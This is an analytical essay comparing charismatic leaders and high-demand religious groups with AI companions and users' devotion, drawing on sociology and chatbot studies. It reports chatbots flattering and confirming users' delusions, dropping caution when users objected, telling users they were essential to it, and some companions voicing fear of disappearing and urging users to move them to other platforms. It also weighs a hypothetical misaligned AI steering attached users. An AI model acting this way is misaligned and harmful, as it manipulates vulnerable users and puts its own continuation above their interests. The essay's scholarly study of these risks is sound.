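# Charismatic leaders, high-demand groups and AI influence over devoted users

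## What is being compared, and why?

A charismatic leader is someone whom followers obey because they see extraordinary qualities in him or her. The sociologist Max Weber called this kind of power charismatic authority, to distinguish it from power that rests on law or custom. In *New Religious Movements*, Bromley (2005) uses a narrower definition for religious movements, in which followers believe that the leader has access to an unseen source of authority, such as revelation. Many charismatic leaders harm nobody, and Bromley mentions Billy Graham and Martin Luther King. But the followers of some leaders have bought land, taken over local government, infiltrated public offices, attacked critics and committed serious crimes. In the best-documented cases, the leader did little of this in person. Followers carried it out after lieutenants in the leader's inner circle turned the leader's wishes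 into plans, orders and resources.

Many people now have a different kind of attachment, to an AI companion, meaning any chatbot that a user treats as a friend, partner or guide, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes that Replika and Character.AI are designed for companionship. Other users grow attached to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some users come to feel they owe the chatbot something. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites research on Replika in which users credited the program with "its own needs and emotions to which the user must attend". If leaders can act through devoted people, could an AI system act through attached users to do physical things it can't do itself?

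Most of the evidence on human leaders and groups comes from two cases. The first is Rajneeshpuram, a city in Wasco County, Oregon, that followers of the Indian teacher Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh (later known as Osho) established in 1981. It had about 7,000 residents by 1984 and was managed by Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela. That year, a group under her contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, hoping to keep local voters away from the county election, and 751 people fell ill. Sheela pleaded guilty in 1986 to attempted murder and assault. Rajneesh denied knowing about the crimes.

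In the 1970s, the Church of Scientology's department for legal affairs and intelligence, the Guardian's Office, ran a campaign called Operation Snow White. Scientologists took jobs in United States government offices, or broke into them, and copied files about their church and its founder, L. Ron Hubbard. The FBI raided church premises in 1977, and federal courts later convicted eleven Scientologists, including Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue Hubbard. Prosecutors did not charge Hubbard himself.

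### The dispute over the word "cult"

Journalists have called both groups cults, but most scholars of religion avoid the word for reasons that affect how the two cases should be read.

The Latin *cultus* means worship or veneration, and archaeologists still use "cult" in that sense. Harvey, in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, recounts how Protestant critics of the mid-nineteenth century used the word to attack new groups such as the Mormons and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Sociologists in the 1930s and 1940s tried to make it a technical term for groups that break with a society's dominant traditions. The hostile sense spread when young people in the West began joining new religions in the 1960s, and by the 1980s the academics who studied these groups had split into two camps. Cultic studies drew largely on psychologists and counsellors, who met people the groups had hurt and gave great weight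 to former members' testimony. The study of new religious movements drew largely on sociologists and historians, who doubted that the ex-members who spoke in public were typical. They also pointed out that these movements lost members at a high rate, which is hard to reconcile with irresistible brainwashing.

The camps also define their subject differently. The International Cultic Studies Association's *Policy Implications of Cultic Studies Research* finds three factors common to most definitions of a cult: a controlling and demanding leader, claims by former members and observers of exploitative manipulation, and reports of abuse from large numbers of former members. Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, objects that definitions of this sort settle in advance whether a movement abuses people or breaks the law, so anyone who wants to find that out has to define the movement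 without reference to either. Defenders of the word "cult" reply, according to Harvey, that its bad name makes it useful because it marks out coercion wherever it occurs, in street gangs and terrorist organisations as well as in religions. Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion, suggests in Erraticus' *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018) calling a group criminal if a court has convicted its leaders or members.

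The dispute over definitions has practical consequences. A parliamentary inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria adopted a definition based on "great or excessive devotion" to a person, idea or thing. Thompson and Doherty (2025), two scholars of religion and law, objected that many law-abiding religious minorities feared a witch-hunt.

"High-demand group" here means a group that asks for much of its members' time, money, obedience and private life, and makes leaving hard. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces the phrase to a 1972 book by Dean Kelley on why conservative churches were growing, which used it as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for sorting observations. By 1979 opponents of the new religions had adopted it as a more persuasive substitute for "cult". Laycock argues that the two terms have become synonyms, and that the newer one makes the old prejudice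 sound like expertise. This is a fair reason not to treat the phrase as neutral. Its advantage is that an outsider can check each part of the definition without assuming any wrongdoing, so even an enclosed monastery would probably qualify.

### Notorious cases and ordinary ones

Rajneeshpuram and the Guardian's Office are famous because of their crimes. A sample of groups chosen because they committed crimes cannot show how often devotion leads to crime.

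Bromley reports that more than 2,000 religious groups were active in the United States when he wrote, half of them established since 1960. Fewer than two dozen groups had been involved in homicides or suicides with multiple deaths since the 1970s. That is roughly one in a hundred, and the ratio probably overstates the risk because the 2,000 excludes groups that had formed and disappeared during that period. Barker also describes the notorious movements as a small, visible part of the whole. Inform, the British charity she founded to provide information about minority religions, had more than 4,500 organisations on file. Harvey, who works at Inform and studies abuse, agrees that the "vast majority" of new religious movements do not turn to violence.

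These counts only partly fit the question here. The salmonella attack killed nobody, and Operation Snow White involved burglary and document theft, so neither would appear among Bromley's two dozen. Harm short of killing seems more common. Harvey examined about 200 movements marked for abuse in Inform's database, though her material included unproven allegations and, she says, came mostly from the media. None of these figures gives a rate for infiltration, sabotage or harassment of critics.

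Notorious cases can show that a mechanism exists and how it works step by step, but finding a trait in a criminal group does not show that the trait produced the crime. Several of the groups that ended in mass death expected an imminent apocalypse. Bromley observes that the Seventh-day Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses, who show no special tendency to violence, expect one too. His model covers the whole conflict between a movement and its opponents, in which each side comes to see the other as dangerous and either may start the violence. A comparison that looked only at the leader's personality would miss the opponents' role.

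The evidence about chatbots has a similar bias. In KQED's podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, the *Rolling Stone* reporter Miles Klee describes a Missouri man who became convinced, through conversations with ChatGPT, that an approaching storm was apocalyptic. He drove off to rescue people and never came back. Klee knows the story because the man's wife contacted him. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), and those whose conversations were uneventful are unlikely to contact reporters.

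### Three readings of the comparison

A language model's persona is the character it presents in conversation, and one model can present different personas to different users. So when a user is devoted to "the AI", it is unclear who or what corresponds to the leader. The comparison has three readings, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

On the mildest reading, a chatbot drifts into the role of a guru without anyone planning it. There is good evidence that users put chatbots in that role. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a cluster of users who addressed the AI as a spiritual or divine authority, with titles such as "goddess", "Lord" and "Archangel Michael", for between about three and more than 200 exchanges. *Technological folie à deux* proposes that a chatbot's behavioural tendencies and the user's cognitive biases form a feedback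 loop. Over a long series of conversations, the loop reinforces false beliefs, deepens the felt relationship and increases isolation, and no step in it requires a goal. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) adapts the AI safety idea of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training measure in a way its designers did not intend. In the social version, the system does this by acting on the user's feelings. The paper suggests that this may be most worrying when neither system nor user intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a manipulator.

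A company or a person may also use a chatbot to steer its users. In that case the human is the leader, and the chatbot is closer to a lieutenant. Companies have enough control over their chatbots to do this. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* reports that when companies removed affectionate behaviour from companion chatbots, or put it behind a paywall, some users suffered "genuine grief" and serious mental health crises. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found in an experiment that AI agents could shift people's financial and emotional decisions. An agent with a hidden incentive had a significant effect even without explicit instructions to manipulate, and participants' comments suggested that they had not suspected a motive. Shifting these decisions is still far from getting someone to commit a crime.

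*AI and My Values* (2026) argues that people are less able to protect themselves against a chatbot than against a human manipulator. People have evolved to detect familiar human motives such as status, affection and resources, while a system's objectives are hidden in its training. The contrast seems overdrawn for devoted people, who misread human leaders too. Members of the Order of the Solar Temple, a secretive esoteric group, believed for years in visitations by spiritual "Masters" that, according to Bromley, a technician was producing with electronic special effects.

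The most alarming reading is that a misaligned AI system might steer attached users for its own ends, pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. None of the studies above demonstrates this, although some transcripts can sound like it. In one case in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user discussing AI sentience offered articles and acquaintances' accounts as evidence against it, and the chatbot dismissed them. The user came to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented", and the chatbot persuaded the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger. A captive mind recruiting an ally might write that, but so might a language model that is merely continuing a familiar kind of story about a captive mind.

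A single conversation will rarely settle which reading is right, but patterns across many users might. Drift should lead users to different beliefs, because each conversation builds on what that user already believes. Steering by a company should push many users towards the same thing, something that benefits the company. A misaligned system would have to push consistently across conversations towards an outcome that neither the users nor the company wanted. However, users who have never met can also end up with similar beliefs through drift. The KQED episode reports that chatbot-fuelled spiritual delusions tend to follow one of three paths (a great awakening, a messianic calling or a coming apocalypse). Klee attributes this to the religious and fringe writing in the training data, which would make it drift even if it looked coordinated from outside.

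### When a likeness supports an inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of an argument from analogy. If a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. Here the source is a leader with devoted followers, and the target is an AI companion with attached users. The further feature is that the devoted people carry out projects, some of them criminal, that they would not otherwise have undertaken.

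The strength of such an argument depends on how the features within each case bear on one another, not on how many features the cases share. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest life on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars and so more like Antarctica, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold works against life. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across two sets of things, whether or not the things look alike.

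The philosopher Paul Bartha's version, which the encyclopedia also presents, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarity and the feature in question, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. *Who's in Charge?* reports that some people call a chatbot "guru", but that similarity is superficial and supports no inference by itself. In the same cluster as the "Lord" and the "Archangel Michael", some users kept some independent judgement, while others deferred entirely on marriage, career changes and spiritual practice. Deference on such important matters is part of how a human leader gets things done, so finding it among chatbot users supports a modest inference. Analogies of this kind usually show that a hypothesis deserves investigation, not how probable it is, and the way notorious cases come to notice is another reason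 to claim no more.

Bartha's second condition requires looking for critical differences. A chatbot differs from a leader like Rajneesh in three obvious ways, and each difference provides a test to apply to every mechanism.

Some mechanisms of influence need bodies. The sociologist Émile Durkheim called the shared exaltation of a dense crowd "collective effervescence", and in Clearer Thinking's *Cults and Social Needs* (2021) Alice Mottola, a student of charismatic movements, attributes it to coordinated bodies as well as coordinated minds. Text on a screen cannot supply coordinated bodies. The test, however, is whether a mechanism needs the leader's body. In the Rajneeshee poisonings, someone had to carry the salmonella into the restaurants, but it did not have to be Rajneesh or even Sheela.

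Some of this influence seems to depend on a group. Members of a high-demand group can watch one another, divide up the work and make doubt embarrassing, whereas a person alone with a chatbot has no fellow members. An operation such as Snow White, in which people in several offices copied material for their superiors, is hard to imagine without an organisation, but confiding a secret takes only two parties.

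The comparison may depend on whether the leader has lasting aims. Bromley lists tactics that leaders use to keep followers dependent on them, including changing the doctrine, raising the demands, creating crises and suppressing dissent. Most of these look like the work of someone who wants to stay in power. Human aims can also shift, and Barker describes charismatic leaders as unpredictable and capable of dramatic changes without warning. But a human leader remembers past quarrels and can wait for a future election, while a chatbot persona may have no aim that outlasts the conversation. A company that runs the persona can supply a lasting aim, so the same chatbot can fail this test if only the persona is compared to the leader and pass if the company is included.

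## How do people become devoted to a leader or a chatbot?

The best-known account of how people join a high-demand group is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), which drew on observation inside a West Coast group from early 1962 to mid-1963. The group had 21 converts by then. Members expected God to return the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. Most lived together and paid their wages into a common fund. Lofland and Stark disguised the group's name, but it was the early American branch of the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose followers the press later called Moonies.

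Lofland and Stark's model has seven conditions, each of which reduces the number of people who might still convert. The first three concern the person before any contact with the group. The person has felt acute strain for a long time, tends to see problems in religious terms instead of psychiatric or political ones, and has become a seeker whom ordinary churches do not satisfy. The strain often came from a familiar problem, such as an unhappy marriage or a failed business. Fourth, the person meets the group at a turning point, for instance after losing a job, leaving college or moving to a new town. Fifth, they form an emotional bond with at least one member, and sixth, they have no outside ties strong enough to pull them the other way. Someone who meets these six conditions becomes what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, who sincerely professes the belief. To become a total convert,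 or "deployable agent", a person must also meet the seventh condition, daily contact with members who are already committed.

In the group Lofland and Stark studied, friendship usually came before belief. They describe conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". One graduate student had turned his life over to the group's missionary, a former professor whom they call Miss Lee, and weeks later he told an observer that he still had not entirely reconciled the doctrine with his intellect. Ties outside the group could also turn people away from it before they stopped believing. A newly married student who had been drifting towards the group arrived in tears before a prayer meeting and said he was finished with it. He had chosen his wife, though he still thought the group's message was probably true, and his belief took months to fade.

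The seventh condition, close contact with other believers, bears most directly on what devoted people will do. In the north-western town where Miss Lee first settled, five people professed her doctrine for many months but committed their time and property only after she moved into the home of two of them, a few dozen yards from the others. Believers who never had such close contact remained "partisan spectators".

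Lofland and Stark built their model from the only 15 converts they had full information on, so it was bound to fit those cases. According to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later maintained that he had meant it as an example of how to model conversion to one particular movement. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, compared the model with ten case studies and singled out two of its conditions, the bonds with members and the intensive contact.

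Stark found more evidence for the importance of bonds when he and William Sims Bainbridge examined Mormon recruitment in 1980. Missionaries converted about one in a thousand of the strangers they called on, but about one in two of the people they met in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. The contrast exaggerates the effect of friendship, since a person who agrees to such a meeting is probably interested already. But *Networks and Religion* (2014) describes instructions for ordinary Mormons to befriend outsiders before bringing up religion, and it credits these members, rather than the missionaries, with most of the recruiting.

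Lewis (2014), in *Social Networks and Conversion*, found that social networks were not always the main way converts first encountered new religions, and that the pattern changed as a movement developed. Barker, in *In God's Name*, describes a woman she calls Amy, who answered an advertisement for yoga classes, moved in with the group that ran them and eventually went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Amy at first found the group friendly and loving, but later found close friendships hard to form because leaders separated members who grew too attached to each other. By then she believed she had nowhere else to go.

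### Barker's workshop guests

In the 1970s many parents and journalists explained conversion more simply, as brainwashing. Eileen Barker, the sociologist who later founded Inform, tested this explanation on the British Unification Church and published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). A member had invited her to study the movement because he thought outsiders relied too much on the press and disaffected former members. Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) that she spent about two years securing independent funding and a complete membership list from which to draw a random sample. She interviewed members, usually for eight hours or more, lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups.

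Barker followed more than a thousand people who had not yet joined the church but attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. The church controlled almost everything about the setting. Guests had few chances to talk among themselves without a member present, and members were likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. Yet ninety per cent did not join, so the setting alone was not enough to convert most people. Most of those who did join had left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's review of the book (1984) put the proportion who were still full-time members after two years at four per cent.

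Marc Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* found something similar in the church's 21-day American workshops. After the first two days 71 per cent of the guests dropped out, and nine per cent eventually joined. Joiners and late dropouts held the same beliefs and felt equally close to the group, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it. This supports Lofland and Stark's sixth condition better than their own data do, because Galanter measured people during the process and could compare those who joined with those who almost did.

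Barker concluded that people could resist the church's methods and that the effects could be reversed. Yet she thought it unlikely that members had chosen freely without any outside pressure, as they claimed. She also had reasons to distrust the evidence for brainwashing. Barker (1986) notes in *Religious Movements* that supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied heavily on former members whom "deprogrammers" had held against their will until they renounced the faith. Those people condemned the groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own.

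Some critics of the church replied that four per cent is a remarkably high proportion to become full-time members after a short workshop. This suggests that the workshops were effective, but not that people cannot resist them. A better reply is that Barker tested the wrong stage. Kent and Lindquist (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, define brainwashing, in its organisational sense, as a regime of harsh punishment, forced confession, isolation, hard labour and intense study. A weekend workshop hardly fits that description. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing explains why some people stay rather than why they join. He held that intense indoctrination makes the thought of leaving so frightening that a nominally free member feels trapped.

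Most of the joiners Barker studied left, which also counts against this version. Her numbers do not refute it, because the process might have worked on the few who stayed, and a count of departures does not show whether they were frightened or contented. The evidence does rule out a technique that produces devotion in everyone exposed to it.

### Why groups ask for sacrifice

The demands a group makes on people may hold them if indoctrination alone doesn't. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American utopian communities founded before the Civil War, nine of which had lasted at least 25 years. In work published in 1968 and 1972, she identified six commitment mechanisms, or practices that bind members to a group. Sacrifice means giving up something valued, such as alcohol or sex, and investment means contributing property or labour that members can't recover if they leave. Renunciation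 means giving up competing relationships, including exclusive ones inside the community, and communion means bonding through shared work and ritual. Mortification means breaking down the private self through confession and criticism, and transcendence means becoming attached to something greater, often through awe of a leader. The communities that lasted used more of these practices, though some may have had more time to develop them.

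For Kanter, sacrifice helps create commitment, since people who have given up a great deal have reason to believe it was worthwhile. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that sacrifice can also work by selecting for committed members. He was concerned with free riders, who enjoy a congregation's warmth but contribute little to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-hearted member gets a benefit worth 5 from belonging and a keen member gets 20. The group then adopts a strange dress code, which is a burden of 8 for each of them. The half-hearted member leaves, and the keen member is now among people who all sing and volunteer, which raises the benefit to 30. Subtracting the burden leaves 22, so the keen member is better off than before the rule. The dress code also makes outside company awkward, which gives those who remain another reason to spend time with the group.

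### Attachment to chatbots

Anyone with a phone can start using a companion chatbot, without attending a workshop or following a dress code. Estimates of how many users become attached depend a good deal on how researchers ask. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. The larger figure probably includes people who were role-playing. One Reddit forum for people with AI partners, whose members include users of general-purpose chatbots, has more than 75,000 members, though joining a forum is not evidence of a relationship.

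Weak outside ties also matter slightly here. In the Character.AI survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but network size and the other personal characteristics in the model together explained only about three per cent of the variation. Single people were slightly less likely to name companionship than people with partners.

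Findings on loneliness and well-being are mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbot use reduced loneliness in the short term, and others that found emotional dependence. In their own survey, heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, but using the chatbot mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This second association was stronger among people who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it a great deal. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it cannot show whether using chatbots for companionship lowered people's well-being or whether people with lower well-being were more likely to use them that way.

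In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether it spoke or wrote and what kind of conversation people had with it. Whatever the version, people who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less socialising. However, the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so lonelier participants may have talked to it more.

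Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a more relevant factor, how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, and followed more than 3,500 people, also for about a month. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less over time, yet their signs of attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. The researchers found no clear benefit to psychological or social health. People who are dependent on something often want it more while enjoying it less, and this pattern looks more like habit than devotion.

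For people whose attachment is much stronger, the best evidence comes from interviews. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people who had AI companions, mostly on general-purpose chatbots, along with 43 survey responses and about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. None of the 13 had set out to find a partner. Several had started by using the chatbot for job applications or creative writing, and affection came later, sometimes after the chatbot abruptly called itself the user's boyfriend or called the user "wife". About half described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent.

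Some participants reported large effects on their lives. One left a religion and attributed the change of belief to the companion's influence. Another said the companion had improved their relationship with their spouse. These are the participants' own explanations, and the study gives no independent way to check them. The participant who left a religion, for example, may have already been leaving it before talking to the chatbot.

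### Commitment or habit?

The order of events in these interviews resembles the one Lofland and Stark found, with attachment first and changes of belief afterwards. But Lofland and Stark's converts had been searching for religious answers before they met the group, whereas Lee and colleagues' participants had been looking for help with a task. A chatbot also provides, without recruiters, the constant access that Miss Lee could offer only by moving in with her converts. Her converts spent those hours hearing that they must win others and support the cause. A companion chatbot with no cause to promote offers contact without that message, so on Lofland and Stark's account its users should become something closer to spectators than deployable agents.

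A cheap, agreeable chatbot companion also requires almost nothing of its users. If Kanter is right that sacrifice creates commitment, most users should remain weakly committed, however fond of it they are. Iannaccone's argument implies instead that a companion that doesn't screen out half-hearted users may still have intensely devoted ones, but the total number of users is very weak evidence of how many.

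The most attached users do face hardships, even if the chatbot didn't impose them. Outsiders mock them, and one of Lee and colleagues' participants told family members that the AI was for business. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many felt that their companions had changed or gone silent. They rebuilt the companions from archives of old conversations, learned how the models worked, or moved the persona to another company's chatbot. The archives would count as investment in Kanter's terms. When one participant's husband asked for the AI relationship to stop, the participant answered that the companion was "very important to me". The newly married student in Lofland and Stark's study had faced a similar choice and gave up the group.

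Users persisted more than habit alone would explain, but nearly all their effort went into keeping the relationship going. Some companions encouraged the move to another platform or expressed a fear of disappearing, and people responded by copying files and changing subscriptions. High-demand groups get far more from their members, including unpaid labour and property. The sample also overrepresents persistent users, because Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from communities of people with AI companions, which were unlikely to include anyone who was indifferent to GPT-5 and stopped using their companion. Barker could tell how weak the workshops' influence was because she counted the guests who went home. A comparable study of companions would enrol users before a disruptive update and count how many gave up their companion.

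## Can an AI persona hold charismatic authority?

People who rebuild a lost companion from old conversations are clearly attached to it, but they don't necessarily obey it. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English version of part of *Economy and Society*, ties authority to the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. Sexual attraction and skill in argument give a person influence, but on his account neither is authority by itself. In his sense, people obey when they take the command itself as their reason for acting, whatever they think of its merits. A user who leaves a job because a chatbot said to is obeying it, while one who leaves because its arguments seem sound is taking advice.

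### What Weber meant by charisma

Weber thought authority is stable only when the people who obey it believe it is legitimate, and he distinguished three types by what they believe. Under legal authority, people believe in a system of rules and obey an official only in matters the rules assign to that office. Traditional authority rests on the belief that old customs are sacred, so people are loyal to whoever holds the position custom has established. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's exceptional holiness, heroism or character, and to whatever that person reveals or commands. Weber did not expect to find any of these simplified types in pure form.

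Weber took the word "charisma", meaning a gift of grace, from the vocabulary of early Christianity. In *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma*, Zadeh recounts how Weber came to apply it to the poet Stefan George, whose followers called him "Master". Weber met George in 1910 and rejected his message, but George's hold over his followers fascinated him. In Weber's finished theory, a leader's exceptional powers need not be real, as long as his followers believe in them. His examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who Weber thought may have been a sophisticated swindler.

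Followers recognise the leader freely, usually because of some sign or miracle, but he considers recognition a duty for everyone the mission calls. He can therefore impose obligations that no rule or custom supports. He also has to keep proving himself. If he fails for long, especially if his followers stop benefiting, his authority will probably disappear. Chinese emperors, for example, did public penance after droughts and defeats, and some misfortunes could force them to abdicate.

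A charismatic leader's staff are disciples he personally calls for their own charismatic qualities. They have no salaries, ranks or fixed duties, and tend to live communally on gifts.

### Do users recognise a chatbot as exceptional?

Weber's definition depends on how followers see the leader, so an AI persona could meet it without being conscious, wise or sincere. Gladden (2014) applied Weber to machines in *The Social Robot as ‘Charismatic Leader’*, before the current chatbots existed. He drew on robot design and fiction to argue that people were trying to create robots that would inspire them by superior morality, enthral them by superhuman knowledge or seduce them by romantic allure. He expected such leaders to emerge from ordinary social life without anyone rationally choosing them. The romantic route is the weakest on Weber's terms, because attraction gives only influence until the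 admirer starts taking orders.

Gladden also asked whether such leadership could be stable. A robot might need great moral and emotional sophistication to lead people, but might then no longer want to lead them. This matters less for a chatbot, because users can submit to a persona that wants nothing. The best evidence that some users do so comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which found users addressing an AI as a divine authority in real conversations.

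The study covered 1.5 million conversations between consumers and the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models did most of the reading. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three ways a chatbot might disempower someone: distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them and taking over their decisions. It also rated four conditions that might make these harms more likely, including authority projection, which it rated severe when a user treated the AI as a sovereign or divine authority and explicitly submitted to it. Finally, the model grouped similar conversations and summarised each cluster, using illustrative phrases that are not verbatim quotes.

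A person labelled a separate sample to check the ratings, and the model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The researchers also noticed that the summaries did not always reflect the conversations accurately. The study is a good guide to the kinds of things that happen, but its estimates of how often they happen are rougher.

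Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three harms, severe distortion of beliefs, was possible in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. Severe authority projection was much rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the study's illustrative figure, one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 a day. These are counts of conversations, not people, and some of the conversations were games. The summaries mention role-play in which the user pretends to be a pet, and code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

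Other users seem to have meant the titles they gave the AI. In one severe cluster, users called the AI "Master" and themselves its "servant" or "dog", and deferred to it on relationships and money. In another, Claude made pronouncements about users' past lives and cosmic missions, often accepting titles such as "goddess" or "mother", and users based major life decisions on what it told them. Many of the people who gave the AI a title kept some judgement of their own, though this was more common in the milder cases. In a cluster rated moderate, users called the AI "Sensei", "boss" or "Guru" and asked it about retirement, relationships and careers. Many of them occasionally rejected its recommendations or corrected its mistakes, even though the cluster includes the phrase "your decisions are ORDERS". People who talk about total obedience don't always practise it, so titles alone are weak evidence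 of authority.

Users' later actions would be better evidence. The study looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had drafted. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, these signs were more common when users projected authority onto the AI or were attached to it. Both were more strongly associated with signs of actual harm than vulnerability or dependency were. This is consistent with the idea that deference leads to action, but the study was observational, and people already inclined to act on strange beliefs may also be inclined to look for a master.

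### Charisma or expertise?

Users may defer to a chatbot because they think it knows the answer, rather than because they find it charismatic. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, argue that none of Weber's three types of authority fits AI. They add a type called rational-technical authority, whose legitimacy comes from statistical optimisation and claims of objectivity. For systems that plan and carry out tasks semi-autonomously, they propose a further "agentic-technical" type, in which responsibility is spread across people and machines. They reserve charisma for individuals such as Martin Luther and Joan of Arc. They were not trying to explain why someone would call a chatbot "Lord", since their paper is about the power of large technology companies over what counts as true, which they compare with the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo.

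*Charismatic machines* (Barisione, 2026) defends the use of Weber's term. It argues that AI systems gain authority by giving a convincing performance of understanding, and that people misperceive them as both human-like and superhuman. This explains why people may confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend and also expect it to know everything, which the technical account leaves out. Barisione also thinks this authority is unstable, because the same people can start blaming the system when they suspect bias or deception. But he is writing about credibility, the power to shape what people accept as knowledge, and a person can believe everything a chatbot says without taking orders from it.

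The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* give each side some support. The researchers sorted 539 conversations with authority projection by the role the user gave the AI. Expert, mentor or adviser was the most common role, ahead of master, divine figure, and parent or partner. The technical account is therefore probably closer to the truth for most of these users, but it fits the minority badly. No expertise bears on a question like "may I sleep now", so a user who asks it is not consulting the AI as an expert.

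Weber's account suggests that habit could also explain some of these cases. He describes charisma as the opposite of everyday routine and uses a different word, "discipline," for prompt, habitual obedience. The study found heavily dependent users who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. They may have been devoted to it, but someone who has asked it about everything for months could ask the same question out of habit.

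### Duty, proof and mission

Recognition is the easiest of Weber's conditions for a persona to meet, but the duty that should follow from it is harder to find. Weber's prophet does not depend on his audience's approval and blames those who ignore him. Claude often gave way to its users instead. In one severe cluster, about pseudoscience and medical conspiracy theories, it was cautious at first but stopped being so when users objected.

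A chatbot can partly prove itself as a charismatic leader must, since it gives users useful help every day, and Weber thought that benefits to followers mattered most. However, every other user of the same model gets similar help, so usefulness cannot show that one user's persona is special. Failure should threaten a charismatic leader's authority, and some evidence suggests that it damages trust in machines too. Torkestani and Mansouri cite laboratory research in which an AI broke an ethical norm, and apologies, denials or technical fixes then restored barely a third of the lost trust. The people in such experiments were not devotees, though. Several of the clusters in *Who's in Charge?* also involve beliefs that no event could disprove, and a persona that talks only about past lives, for example, makes no claims that later events could contradict.

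In the clusters about cosmic identity, users told Claude that they themselves were prophets, time-travellers or divine incarnations, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. In Weber's terms, the user was claiming charisma and the chatbot was the first disciple. Some of these users also cited other companies' chatbots as independent confirmation. Weber expected rival prophets to fight because only one of them could be right, but several chatbots given the same story by the same user may all agree with it.

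A charismatic leader calls people to a cause, but most of the missions in these conversations were about the user's own destiny. The AI came closest to having a cause of its own in a cluster of users who believed they were awakening a conscious machine and took titles such as "Keeper" and "Memory Guardian". Claude frequently told them that they were essential to it. A user who accepts that role takes on obligations to the persona, which is closer to Weber's idea of duty than anything in the other clusters.

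AI personas have almost no disciples to serve as their staff, as Sheela did for Rajneesh and the Guardian's Office did for Hubbard. Most attached users are alone with their companion, although users of the so-called Spiral Personas have found one another online. Weber thought authority could exist without a staff, as it does for the head of a household. The AI that a user calls "Daddy" and asks for permission could perhaps have authority in the same way. But Weber adds that controlling a considerable number of people normally takes a staff, so a persona without disciples might run one person's life but would be unable to run a community like Rajneeshpuram.

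### What happens when the model changes?

Charisma depends on a personal bond, so it cannot directly survive the loss of the leader, as the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* explains. To continue, the group has to turn personal devotion into a settled way of deciding who rules. Weber called this process routinization and expected it to result in traditional authority, legal authority or a mixture of the two. LibreTexts' *Charismatic Authority* lists his six methods of finding a successor. Followers may search for a new leader or rely on a revelation. The old leader or a qualified staff may name someone. Charisma may also be inherited or become attached to an office, so that whoever holds the office is thought to have it.

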